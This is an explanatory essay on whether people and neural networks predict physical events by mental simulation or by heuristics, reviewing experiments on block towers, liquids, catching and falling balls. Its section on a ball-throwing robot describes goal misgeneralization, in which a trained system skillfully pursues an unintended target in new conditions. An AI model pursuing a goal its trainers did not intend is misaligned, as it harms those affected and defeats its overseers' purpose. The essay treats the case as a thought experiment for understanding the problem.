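# Simulation or heuristics in physical reasoning, and what each predicts about behavior in unfamiliar situations

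## Two accounts of how people reason about physical events

Intuitive physics is the everyday ability to predict what objects will do, such as that a cup pushed off a table will drop or that a badly stacked pile of plates will probably fall. People make such judgments quickly and without training in physics, though they make systematic mistakes. Cognitive scientists have disagreed for decades about the mental process behind this ability. Some hold that people run an approximate simulation of the scene in their heads, while others hold that they use heuristics, simple rules that give an answer directly from a few features of the scene. Researchers now ask much the same question about artificial neural networks, because the answer should bear on how AI systems behave in situations unlike their training.

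### One tower, judged twice

Take a slightly crooked tower of five wooden blocks, and the question whether it will fall.

One way to answer is to build a mental model of the tower and run it. The person turns the visual image into a description of each block's position, tilt and rough weight. They can't judge positions exactly from a glance, so the description contains some error. The person then uses approximate rules about gravity and contact to work out where the blocks would be a moment later, and repeats this from each new arrangement until the blocks have settled or tumbled. They run the model a second and third time, starting from slightly different positions that fit the same glance. If the tower collapses in most of the runs, they answer that it will probably fall. This answer is unreliable when there are few runs. If a tower collapses in 70 percent of all possible runs, a person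 who does only three will still see it stand in at least two of them about one time in five.

The other way is to apply a rule such as "if it is tall, it falls". The person estimates the height, compares it with a rough threshold and answers, without imagining the blocks moving. The rule is fast, doesn't require guessing the weight of any block, and is right often enough for the towers that children build. But it wrongly predicts that a tall tower on a broad, solid base will fall, and it doesn't predict where the blocks will land.

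A simulation predicts an outcome by advancing a representation of the scene step by step, and each intermediate state represents a possible state of the world. A heuristic maps features of a situation directly to a judgment and works only within a limited range of situations. Both can produce the same answer for the same tower of blocks, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

The state of a scene is the set of variables that suffice to determine what happens next. For the tower, these include the blocks' positions, velocities and masses, and the friction between them, but not the color of the paint. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) describe the machinery in computer science terms in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, although they doubt that it explains much of human thought. A physics engine, the software that moves objects in video games,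 has an update rule that takes the complete state of the scene at time T and computes the complete state at T + Δ, where Δ is a small increment. Repeating the calculation produces a whole trajectory. When the starting state is uncertain, the engine can draw many starting states at random and run each one. Psychologists call the proposed mental counterpart the intuitive physics engine.

*Chain-of-Time* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same idea as a chain of states. The first operation converts the image into a state X₀. The second, the simulator, turns X₀ into X₁, X₁ into X₂ and so on, adding a little noise each time. Each state depends only on the one just before it. A third operation can turn the last state back into a mental picture, but it is optional because a person may know that the tower falls without seeing it fall.

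A process can take several steps without being a simulation, because its intermediate steps may not correspond to moments in the physical event. Suppose a computer stores a drawing of the letter F as a grid of numbers and has to rotate it by a quarter turn. It can swap the grid's rows with its columns and then reverse the order of the numbers in each row. The result is correct, but the intermediate grid shows a mirror image of the F, which never appears when the letter is turned flat on a table. The same is true of a decision tree for judging which way a balance beam will tip. Someone might first compare the weights on the two sides and then, if these are equal, compare their distances from the pivot, but neither comparison corresponds to a moment in the beam's movement.

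Response times can indicate whether people are simulating an event or using a heuristic. In one experiment that Davis and colleagues recount, Schwartz and Black showed people two touching gears with a mark on each and asked whether the marks would meet when the gears turned. People who imagine the gears turning should take longer for larger rotations, while people who compare the two lengths of rim between mark and contact point should take about the same time whatever the angle. The response times largely matched these predictions, and realistic drawings encouraged people to imagine the rotation while schematic ones encouraged them to compare lengths.

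### What a world model includes

A world model is a representation of an environment's states and of how they change. Balaban and Ullman, in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, emphasize the changes when they write that people build world models that simulate the dynamics of the real world. In AI research, the term sometimes refers only to a record of the current state. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, collects several definitions and describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, with the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a look-up table, a list of memorized answers. The next is a map of the planets, which shows which one is nearest the Sun but not where they will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can predict, for example, what would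 happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier.

Saying only that a mind or machine "has a world model" conveys little, because world models differ in which dynamics they include, if any. A map shows states but not how they change, and an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, reproduces only the motions its maker built into its gears.

### From Craik to the game engine

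The idea of simulation is older than cognitive science. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and can try out actions on it before taking them. Craik divided reasoning into three stages: translating external events into symbols, deriving further symbols from these, and translating the result back into events. Craik gave the example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that its output follows the water level. For Craik, a model had to work the same way as the thing modeled in the relevant respects, but it did not have to resemble it. Craik saw models as useful because testing a bridge in thought is cheaper than building it and sending a train across. Craik also expected every such model to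 break down somewhere, because it is only an analogy.

Around 1970 Roger Shepard and colleagues gave the idea experimental support with studies of mental rotation. They proposed that people turn imagined objects through transformations that obey the constraints on real ones. Over the following two decades, much of the research on physical judgment instead looked for the perceptual cues people use to judge simple scenes, such as two balls colliding. To judge which ball is heavier, for instance, someone might use the angles at which the balls fly apart or the ratio of their speeds before and after the collision. Michael McCloskey and colleagues meanwhile studied errors, such as many people's expectation that a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving. McCloskey attributed this error to a mistaken theory of motion in which a moving object carries an inner "impetus". Such a theory is neither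 a simulation nor a set of unrelated shortcuts, and the field has always included other positions as well. Some researchers have proposed that people use formal logic, and others that they use a qualitative physics, reasoning in terms like "rising" and "touching" without exact quantities.

Simulation returned to prominence in the 2010s. In 2013 Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed the intuitive physics engine and tested it on judgments about block towers. Other groups soon applied similar models to liquids and bouncing balls. The approach was attractive because it was general. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) explain in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* that a limited set of principles about how objects interact yields predictions for an almost unlimited range of scenes, including scenes with entirely new objects.

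Critics replied that the engine needs too much information and too much computation. People know that the contents of a closed grocery bag will still be in it when they get home, even if they have no idea what those contents are. A physics engine would need the position and shape of every item to predict this, whereas a rule about containers gives the answer immediately. *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, by Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, sets out three commitments that any simulation theory must accept and argues that stating them openly makes the theory less plausible. Davis and colleagues conclude that simulation is at most a small part of a larger system.

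"At most a small part" is still a concession, and supporters of simulation have made similar ones. Davis and colleagues quote work from 2013 in which Smith and other supporters allowed that people may sometimes reason qualitatively instead. Many researchers now see a continuum from step-by-step simulation to single rules, partly because any practical simulation takes shortcuts. It can jump from one bounce of a ball to the next without computing the flight between them. It can also replace complicated shapes with crude ones, and people seem to do something similar. In *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) draw on an experiment in which 178 people pressed a key when they thought a moving shape had reached a hidden one. They responded about 31 milliseconds earlier when the hidden shape's notched side faced the collision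 than when a bulging side did, as if their minds had partly filled in the notch.

The other reason is that some models that combine the two methods fit people's behavior better than models that use only one. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people’s reaction time*, found signs of both in how long people took to judge the path of a ball. Smith and colleagues found the same for balance beams, and *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) proposes that people simulate short events and switch to heuristics when simulation becomes computationally demanding. However, a symposium at the Vision Sciences Society, *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* (2026), still presented heuristics and simulation as competing accounts.

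Heuristics are narrow by definition, but other kinds of rules can apply broadly. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that a core set of rules about very general physical behavior could be about as flexible as a simulator. Good performance across many kinds of scene is therefore evidence against a collection of narrow shortcuts, but it does not establish that people are simulating.

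### How the dispute reached AI

AI researchers had an early version of this debate. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks using a handwritten model of a tabletop. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, which did not scale to realistic settings, and argued that the world is its own best model. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* attributes the idea's revival to systems that learn their models, so people no longer have to write them by hand.

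Those systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for what may be billions of examples. The network's designers choose the examples and the target, but they do not write the procedure by which the network gets from input to output, and they usually do not know what it is.

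A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences of tokens, which may be pieces of words, moves in a game or street directions. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at each position use information from other positions. Most large language models are transformers, and they are trained primarily to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. A reinforcement learning agent, which can also be a neural network, learns by acting. It observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The term "world model" has a more exact meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

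A situation is out-of-distribution for a system when it is unlike the data or situations the system was trained on, so the same scene can be routine for a person and out-of-distribution for a machine. Mitchell gives the example of an agent that learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bat a ball at a wall of bricks. When researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change that would hardly trouble a human player, the agent's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned pixel patterns specific to the original screen rather than anything like the concept of a paddle. In another case, a network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and its developers noticed that it was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture included a ruler. Malignant lesions in the training photographs had more often had a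 ruler beside them, so this heuristic worked on those photographs, but it was useless for diagnosis.

Much larger networks may work in the same way, with far more rules. In 2024, a group of student researchers examined a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", many small decision rules that each cover a part of the board. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, suggests that large language models may owe both their successes and their remaining brittleness to such collections of rules. Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture of heuristics and models, but have to rely on compact, abstract models because their memory and energy are limited, whereas a network with billions of weights has room for an enormous number of special cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*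 (2025) compares the most dismissive version of this position to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge table. The paper then presents contrary evidence from researchers who study the internal computations of networks.

The opposing claim is that good prediction at sufficient scale forces a network to learn a world model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that predicts it accurately has to learn about the people and events that produced it. Quanta Magazine attributes a similar view to Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah. In early 2025, Mitchell judged that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still lacking. Models have changed a great deal since then, but their capabilities alone don't show how they work internally.

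The two claims are also more compatible than they sound. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, argues that networks are bags of heuristics and that they generalize when they combine learned heuristics in ways absent from the training data. If so, success in a new situation would not by itself rule out heuristics. Finding a representation of the situation inside the network would not rule them out either. The students who studied the Othello network agreed that its internal activity encodes the board position, but disputed that a single, compact procedure computes it.

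## What each account predicts when conditions change

A heuristic and a simulation can produce the same predictions in every situation a person or machine has met so far, but different predictions in the next one. How the predictions differ depends on what has changed. A ball rolling off a table is a simple enough case that we can calculate the difference exactly.

### A ball leaves a table

A ball leaves the edge of a table at horizontal speed v. If air resistance is negligible, it keeps that horizontal speed while gravity accelerates it downward at g. A fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, so the ball lands at a distance of v√(2h/g). If the table is 1.25 m high and g is rounded to 10 m/s², the fall lasts half a second at any speed. Someone who practices only at this table can ignore physics and use the rule "the distance in meters is half the speed in meters per second", which is exact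 there. For example, a ball at 4 m/s lands 2 m away.

A simulator takes more calculations to get to 2 m. Suppose it advances the ball in steps of a tenth of a second. Each step moves the ball 0.4 m outward, and its height falls from 1.25 m to 1.20, 1.05, 0.80, 0.45 and 0 m. After five steps the ball is on the floor, 2 m from the table.

If the table is raised to 5 m, the fall lasts one second and the ball lands 4 m away. The rule still gives 2 m because it doesn't include height. The simulator starts from the new height, runs for ten steps and gives 4 m.

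On the Moon, where g is about 1.6 m/s², the ball takes 1.25 seconds to fall from the low table and lands 5 m away. The rule still predicts 2 m, as does a simulator with gravity fixed at Earth's value. Only a simulator with adjustable gravity can predict 5 m, and it must have the right value for the Moon.

| Ball at 4 m/s | Actual distance | Rule: half the speed | Simulator, gravity fixed | Simulator, gravity adjusted |
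|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low table, Earth | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| High table, Earth | 4 m | 2 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| Low table, Moon | 5 m | 2 m | 2 m | 5 m |
| High table, Moon | 10 m | 2 m | 4 m | 10 m |

These predictors are invented for illustration, and the numbers come from school mechanics. Simulation alone evidently doesn't guarantee success in new conditions, because a simulator can handle changes only in the variables that it represents and can adjust. The high table on the Moon is the most informative scene because all three predictions differ there.

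### Signs of a simulator

Researchers can rarely observe the procedure directly, so they need signs of it in behavior. The signs below follow from the definitions and the example, and researchers have already run experiments with people on some of them.

A simulator uses the same variables for many judgments. Someone who simulates the fall and learns that the table is 5 m high, not 1.25 m, should correct both the landing distance, from 2 m to 4 m, and the fall time, from half a second to one second. Someone who uses a separate rule for each judgment could change one answer without changing the other.

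*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* makes a similar point with a squash player who takes up pool. A player who predicts from speed, hardness and friction only has to change the values, while knowing that a shot bouncing above the service line tends to come back high doesn't help at pool. The study tested 71 people on five tasks, such as judging how towers topple and which of two lifted canisters is heavier, and people who did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In a further 219 people, scores on a short version of the test correlated with accuracy at judging whether a household object would stay put on a ramp. The correlation was about 0.34, or about 0.25 after controlling for mental rotation and face memory. If people use the same variables across tasks, one would expect a common ability like this. A stricter test would be whether a person uses the same estimate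 of, say, friction in two tasks, which these results don't show.

If people simulate, their errors should also have a common source. Simulation always takes some shortcuts, so mistakes alone don't count against it. For example, a simulator might move the ball down during each step at the speed it will reach only at the end of that step. The simulated ball then falls a little too fast and lands about 0.2 m short in the low-table, high-table and Moon cases alike. If the same simulator is used to choose the speed that will put the ball in a bucket 2 m from the low table, it computes a fall of only 0.45 seconds. The chosen speed is therefore 4.4 m/s, and the real ball flies 2.2 m. The same flaw makes predictions fall short and aimed balls overshoot, so the errors in two tasks can look quite different and still come from one simulator.

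*Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, by Smith, Battaglia and Vul, describes an experiment in which students watched a ball swinging on a cord on a computer screen. In one task they moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the cord, and in the other they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would drop into a fixed bucket. The screen hid the ball's flight. The students tended to place the bucket too close to the center in the catching task, and in the releasing task their ball often overshot the bucket. A single model with the correct laws of flight, plus uncertainty about the scene and the timing of the hand, predicted the errors in both tasks, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. It did so even though the students' errors on matched trials correlated at only 0.35, which might suggest two unrelated heuristics.

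The same students then drew the ball's path on paper, and the model did not fit their drawings. Only 7 of the 32 drew paths roughly consistent with the physics. People apparently have more than one way of answering questions about the same event, so a researcher who finds that people simulate in one task can't assume they do in another.

Response time is another sign of whether people simulate. With steps of a tenth of a second, the simulator needs five steps for the low table, ten for the high one and about thirteen for the low table on the Moon, while the rule needs one division each time. If people simulate, they should take longer over longer events, as they did over larger rotations in the gear experiment. Small errors should also add up and make the answer less certain. The difference in time can easily disappear, though, because a simulator can take bigger steps when the event is long.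 People can also answer without running the simulation. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) describes an experiment in which people watched a bouncing ball and guessed which of two targets it would reach first. When the layout meant that any possible path had to reach one target first, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation model predicted.

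A simulator should also be able to answer new questions about a familiar scene. If a board 1 m high stands 1.2 m from the low table, the simulator predicts that the ball will hit it, because its third step puts the ball at exactly that distance and only 0.80 m up. The rule still gives 2 m. Questions about the past are a harder case. In *Multimodal Inference Through Mental Simulation*, people judged where a ball dropped into a box with obstacles would land and, in a separate task, which hole a ball had come from. A simulator can answer the second question by trying each hole and comparing the results with the evidence. A rule that maps holes to landing places would have to be supplemented or inverted to answer it.

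The pattern of errors, and what happens after a correction, may be the most useful evidence for telling simulation from heuristics. On the Moon, the true distance is 2.5 times what a simulator with fixed gravity predicts, at any height and speed, so a single wrong value explains every error. If a simulator and a rule user both watch one ball land 5 m from the low lunar table, the simulator can work out that gravity on the Moon is 1.6 m/s² and predict 10 m for the high table at the same speed. The rule user can learn that the distance is now 1.25 times the speed, which is correct for the low table, but will wrongly predict 5 m for the high one.

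### Gravity as a test

Catching a fly ball in baseball is close to a real version of the lunar table. A well-known rule lets the player catch the ball without knowing where it will land. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains the rule with an imaginary screen between the player and the ball. If the ball's image on the screen speeds up as it rises, the ball will fly over the player's head, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. The player only has to run so that the image rises at a steady speed. This rule doesn't use gravity, but a player who calculated the trajectory would need it, along with the ball's initial speed and angle, its mass and the friction of the air, as *Embodied Heuristics* points out.

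*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) compared a version of the rule with a model that includes gravity. The gravity model estimates the remaining flight time as 2sγ̇/(gθ), where s is the ball's diameter, γ̇ is how fast the ball's angle above the horizon is growing, g is gravitational acceleration, and θ is the angle the ball takes up in the player's view. A player who assumes the wrong g misjudges the time and runs a different path. In normal gravity the two models predict almost the same paths, so earlier experiments could not distinguish them.

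The researchers therefore had eleven people chase a virtual soccer ball in gravity that was normal, 10 percent weaker or 10 percent stronger. The runners' paths changed with gravity as the gravity model predicted. The optical rule could not reproduce the pattern, even with additional adjustable parameters. The gravity model fitted the paths best when it assumed that runners used a weighted average of about 19 percent Earth's gravity and 81 percent the virtual scene's. If people did the same at the low table on the Moon, they would predict about 3.5 m, between the 2 m they would predict with fixed gravity and the correct 5 m. This extrapolates far beyond the 10 percent changes tested, but it shows that predictions can fall between those for fixed and fully adjusted gravity.

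The same runners also pressed a button when they thought the ball had come back down to eye level. The ball had disappeared by then, and the timing of their presses suggested that Earth's gravity now counted for about half. Aguado and López-Moliner think that people rely more on prior knowledge when they can no longer see the ball. This is plausible, but it means that a person uses more than one value of gravity in a single trial, whereas the simplest version of a shared simulator would use the same value for everything.

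Findings from other studies differ on how easily people can change their expectation of gravity. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) reviews an experiment on a space shuttle in which astronauts caught balls that moved toward them at constant speed. On the third day in space they started moving their hands too early, as if the balls would accelerate, and they still did so on the fifteenth day. People who trained with weightless balls in virtual reality improved over the first five or six attempts, then stopped improving before they reached their normal performance.

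*Realizing the gravity of the simulation* (Rock, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) found more flexibility. Twenty people made 50 jumps in a harness that reduced their effective gravity by about half. Back in normal gravity, their calf muscles tensed more weakly and later before landing than before the experiment, as though the fall would still be slow. Perhaps people adjust gravity more readily for their own bodies than for other objects. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. For example, this one only halved gravity, while the other removed it completely.

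### What else could pass these tests

The formula v√(2h/g) gives the right answer in every row of the table without simulating the fall, and it isn't a narrow shortcut. Davis and Marcus raise this problem for an earlier version of the pendulum experiment, where a physics engine and a pair of formulas would produce the same responses, so only something like response times might distinguish them. The model that Smith and colleagues fitted to their students calculates the flight with the standard equations of motion, and the successful outfielder model also uses formulas. Both results are good evidence that people take physical variables into account, but much weaker evidence that they step through the event.

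People can predict a lot from a rule that isn't a complete formula. Davis and Marcus point out, for example, that a large pair of gears works the same way as a small one, and that a toy that fits in a box will also fit in a larger one. Someone who knows that a ball falling from four times the height lands twice as far away, and who remembers the 2 m from the low table, can predict 4 m for the high table without simulating anything. To deal with the board in the ball's path, this person needs another rule about the ball's height along the way. Each new kind of question adds to the list of rules, whereas someone who simulates the fall can answer many of these questions from the intermediate states already computed. If someone could answer a wide range of unexpected questions, simulation would be the simpler explanation.

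Failure is just as hard to interpret, because a simulator can contain wrong laws. A simulator in which a ball flies straight out until it runs out of "impetus" and then drops would be wrong on Earth as well as on the Moon, but it would still be a simulator. Defenders of simulation could therefore explain away any mistake. Davis and Marcus object that people who seem to understand the physics of block towers make basic errors about balance beams, even though a balance beam can be built as a kind of tower. They argue that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone specifies which problems people solve with the simulator. This seems right, but the heuristic account doesn't predict anything either if critics of simulation can add a new heuristic after each success.

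A system may also mix the two methods, as people seem to do. If it applies the rule at the familiar table and simulates everywhere else, its quick answers at that table would reveal little about what it does on the Moon. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) describes a framework in which people choose whichever strategy makes the best use of limited mental resources. Conversely, what look like several heuristics may be one predictive process under different conditions. *Computational elements of natural vision* raises the question of how people would decide when to switch between the various rules proposed for catching fly balls, and points to a model that treats catching as a single control problem.

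How much a test reveals about a machine depends largely on its training data. A network trained on thousands of tables between 0.5 and 5 m high could store a separate rule for each small range of heights and pass a test at 3.27 m, because that height, though it may be new, lies between familiar ones. A table 20 m high would be a better test. An unfamiliar gravity would be better still, provided that the network gets some evidence of what the gravity is, since even a perfect simulator would need that to predict the outcome reliably.

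### The same throw with a goal

Predicting where a ball will land doesn't determine where to throw it. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to throw its ball into whichever bucket is red, and rewards it when it does. Throughout training, the red bucket is on the left and a blue one is on the right. A robot that aims for the left bucket then earns the same reward on every throw as one that aims for the red bucket. Which target the robot learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when several fit its data.

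If the buckets are swapped so that red is on the right, and the robot still throws skillfully into the left-hand bucket, this is goal misgeneralization. The robot is competently pursuing, in a new environment, an unintended goal that training did not distinguish from the intended one. This thought experiment is about how the goal relates to the method of prediction. Experiments are needed to find out how often real trained agents misgeneralize in this way.

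If the table is also raised to 5 m and each bucket stands 2 m from the point below the robot's hand, the fall lasts one second, so the correct speed is 2 m/s. A robot that learned on the low table to throw at a speed in m/s equal to twice the distance in metres will throw at 4 m/s. This gives four combinations.

| | Aims for red (intended) | Aims for left (unintended) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Ball lands in the red bucket | Ball lands in the blue bucket |
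| Heuristic | Ball flies 2 m past the red bucket | Ball flies 2 m past the blue bucket |

If a ball in the blue bucket does damage, the simulator robot with the unintended target is the worst of the four, because its good physics lets it hit that target. The heuristic robot with the same target misses because the table is higher, and its trainer will probably notice that something is wrong. On the old table, the heuristic still works and the robot hits the blue bucket every time. A robot can achieve a wrong goal in a new situation only if its skills still work there, but those skills don't have to come from a simulator.

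Planning, which means choosing actions by evaluating their predicted consequences, shows most clearly why the two questions are separate. The robot considers various speeds and directions, predicts where each throw will land, and picks the one that ends nearest to the target. Its predictions depend on speed, direction, height and gravity. It uses the target only afterwards, to compare the predicted landing places. Replacing "red" with "left" therefore changes the robot's choice but not its predictions, and a researcher who understood only the robot's physics could not tell which bucket it was going to aim for. A world model still limits which goals a system can have, even though it doesn't select one. For example, a robot whose internal representation omitted color could not aim for red.

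A robot that relies on heuristics may fail without pursuing a different goal. Suppose training left the robot with two habits, "turn left" and "release when red is straight ahead". They worked together as long as the red bucket was on the left. After the swap, the robot turns left, sees blue and never throws.

A single heuristic can look purposeful. A cart that steers toward anything red will follow a red bucket around a room, and an observer might conclude that it wants to reach the bucket. Putting a fence between them can help distinguish this heuristic from planning. If the only route to the bucket starts with a turn away from it, a planner with an adequate model of the room can take the detour, while the cart will drive into the fence. But a heuristic for getting around fences could produce the same detour, so one success wouldn't prove that a cart plans.

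An observer can also mistake a robot's wrong physics for a wrong goal. If the red bucket is 2 m from the low table on the Moon and the blue one is behind it at 5 m, a robot that aims for red but assumes Earth's gravity throws at 4 m/s, and the ball lands in the blue bucket every time. Someone who saw only where the ball landed would think the robot preferred blue. To check whether it does, the observer could swap the buckets in Earth's gravity, where the robot's physics is known to work, and test lunar gravity separately with a single bucket.

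## Experiments on human physical judgment

The best-known evidence that people simulate physical events comes from their judgments about towers of toy blocks. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) built a computer model of an intuitive physics engine that predicts how likely people think a particular tower is to fall. Critics have since found several judgments that no such engine should produce.

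### Towers of ten blocks

As in the earlier example of the crooked tower, the model runs the scene several times, each time shifting the true position of every block by a small random amount. A standard physics engine moves the blocks under gravity, friction and collisions, with a weak random push to represent a possible breeze or bump. The model's prediction is the share of blocks that fall, averaged over the runs. For a tower of ten blocks, if none fall in one run, four fall in the next and eight fall in a third, the prediction is 40 percent.

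The amount of uncertainty depends on σ, the typical error in a block's position, and φ, the strength of the push. The model matched people's judgments best when σ was a fifth of a block's shorter side and φ was about the strength of a light tap.

In the first experiment, 13 people rated on a seven-point scale whether each of 60 towers would fall, and rated every tower six times. Their average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. With σ and φ set to zero, the engine computes what would really happen, and the correlation drops to 0.64. People were right only about 66 percent of the time, so the model did well largely because its errors matched theirs. One tower stood but was so delicately balanced that almost any small shift would have brought it down. The model predicted that it would almost certainly fall, and people rated it among the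 least stable.

After each answer, the participants saw what happened to the tower, so they might have learned a rule for these particular towers. However, practice had no measurable effect on their answers, and the average ratings of ten other people who got no feedback correlated with theirs at 0.95.

Battaglia and colleagues also estimated that a person makes roughly three to seven runs. They compared the variability of people's answers with that of the model's answers, since more runs should make answers steadier. In the earlier example of a tower that collapses in 70 percent of runs, a person would misjudge the tower about one time in five with three runs and one time in eight with seven, so a handful of runs gives a useful but unreliable answer.

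A good match on one task could come from luck or from choosing σ and φ to fit the data. The other experiments are more convincing because Battaglia and colleagues had less freedom to adjust the model. In one, ten people judged which way towers would fall, and the model kept the values of σ and φ from the first experiment. For 89 percent of the towers, the average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's.

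Two further experiments used heavy and light blocks, which people could tell apart by color. The heavy blocks weighed ten times as much as the light ones. Some towers came in pairs that had the same shape but had the heavy blocks in different places. A rule that uses only a tower's shape must give the same answer for both towers in a pair. People gave different answers for the two, and the differences correlated with the model's at 0.73 for whether the tower would fall and at 0.50 for the direction.

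In the last and most varied experiment, ten people saw red and yellow blocks arranged on a table, some of them in stacks, and judged which color would be more likely to end up on the floor if something bumped the table. Some tables had raised obstacles at their edges, and in one condition an arrow showed where the bump would come from. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.89 without the arrow and 0.86 with it. When the model left out the obstacles, the correlations fell to 0.68 and 0.64. Leaving out the arrow's direction lowered the 0.86 only to 0.82, which was not a significant difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people took the obstacles into account than that they used the arrow.

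### How much does height explain?

Battaglia and colleagues found that simulation consistently predicted people's answers better than combinations of the tower's geometric features did, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. They also had to use a new combination of features for each experiment.

The simulation's margin over a simple height rule was smaller than this may suggest. In a forerunner of the study, *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics*, Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2011) found that tower height correlated with people's ratings at 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the simulation. Top-heaviness correlated at 0.43 and lean at 0.22. Tall towers tend to be less stable, so a height rule and a simulation often agree. When Hamrick and colleagues removed this overlap statistically, the simulation still correlated with people's ratings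 at 0.79, and height at 0.52. They then showed nine people 108 towers of equal height, for which a height rule always gives the same answer. The simulation's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.76.

People evidently do something that a height rule can't, but height also affects their answers in a way that the simulation doesn't capture. In the same study, the engine without noise did almost as well as the noisy one on towers of equal height, at 0.73, so the assumed uncertainty explained little there. People's ratings also predicted one another better than the model predicted them, so people share some habit that the model lacks.

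In one task, people predicted how far a tower's blocks would fall, and the height rule matched their answers better than the simulation did. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that people may use heuristics instead when a simulation would take too much time and precision to be useful. This is plausible for distance, because how far the blocks travel depends on a series of collisions, each of which magnifies earlier errors, while the first moments of a collapse often determine whether a tower falls.

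### Water and honey

Physics engines handle rigid blocks best, so liquids are a harder test. Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, showed people a still picture of a liquid above solid obstacles. In one experiment people estimated what percentage of the liquid would end up to the right of a divider, and in the other how much would land in a cup, also as a percentage. The liquid behaved like water in some scenes and like honey in others. People saw it move only during practice.

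The main model represents the liquid as a set of particles, each with a position, velocity, mass, density and pressure. At every step, it calculates the density and pressure around each particle from nearby particles, uses these to find the particle's acceleration, and then updates its velocity and position. Different rules for how neighboring particles interact make the liquid thin or sticky. The researchers compared this model with a simulation of hard marbles, a simpler simulation, a neural network trained to recognize patterns, and a rule that liquid moves downward unless something blocks it.

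The physically motivated particle models gave the best single account of people's answers across both experiments and both liquids. They needed only about a hundred particles or fewer, while video games commonly use thousands. A crude computation therefore seems to be enough to match people's estimates, which bears on critics' argument that nobody could compute the flow of a liquid in their head.

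However, the model shouldn't be taken as a description of what happens in the brain. The implementation that Bates and colleagues used advances in steps of 0.0002 seconds, or 5,000 steps per second of flow. They point out that other versions of the method remain stable with steps of a hundredth of a second, and that their theory doesn't depend on the particular algorithm. That makes the theory more believable, but it also means the fit supports a general kind of process more than any specific one.

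### Curved tubes and falling balls

McCloskey and colleagues found that many people expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, when it goes straight. Noise in a mental simulation can't easily explain this mistake. If people simulated the motion with the correct laws but a slightly wrong starting position, their predictions would scatter to both sides of the straight path instead of consistently bending in the direction of the tube's curve.

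Supporters of simulation reply that the early experiments used unnatural tasks. People usually saw a static diagram and drew a path on paper, and even then most of them often answered correctly. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews much evidence for this reply. People answered more accurately about water leaving a curved hose than about a ball leaving a curved tube, although the two problems are physically the same. They also made fewer impetus errors with animations than with still pictures.

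Another experiment in the review used a sphere falling off a raised surface. As with the ball and table, only the height determines how long the fall takes. In a moving version of the task, people could imagine the fall, and their estimates depended on height alone. In a static version, their eye movements indicated that they were not imagining it, and the sphere's speed also wrongly influenced their estimates.

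Both sides have some difficulty explaining the hose result. It shows that people know more than their answers to the tube problem suggest, but a general simulator that applies the same laws everywhere should not do better with water than with a ball. Bates and colleagues propose that people have more than one system for physical reasoning. Perception and action would draw on accurate physical knowledge, while deliberate reasoning about a diagram would rely on something more flexible and less accurate. This would also explain why the students in the pendulum experiment could place a bucket sensibly and then draw an impossible path.

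Some errors persist in realistic conditions, though. When a person drops a ball while walking, the ball keeps moving forward as it falls. In one study that Vicovaro describes, about half of the people predicted that the ball would drop straight down. The researchers then asked people to walk along a path with a real ball and release it so that it hit a target on the floor. About half released it directly above the target and missed. In another study, people watched videos and animations of an object falling along a curve, and about half reported that it had fallen straight down.

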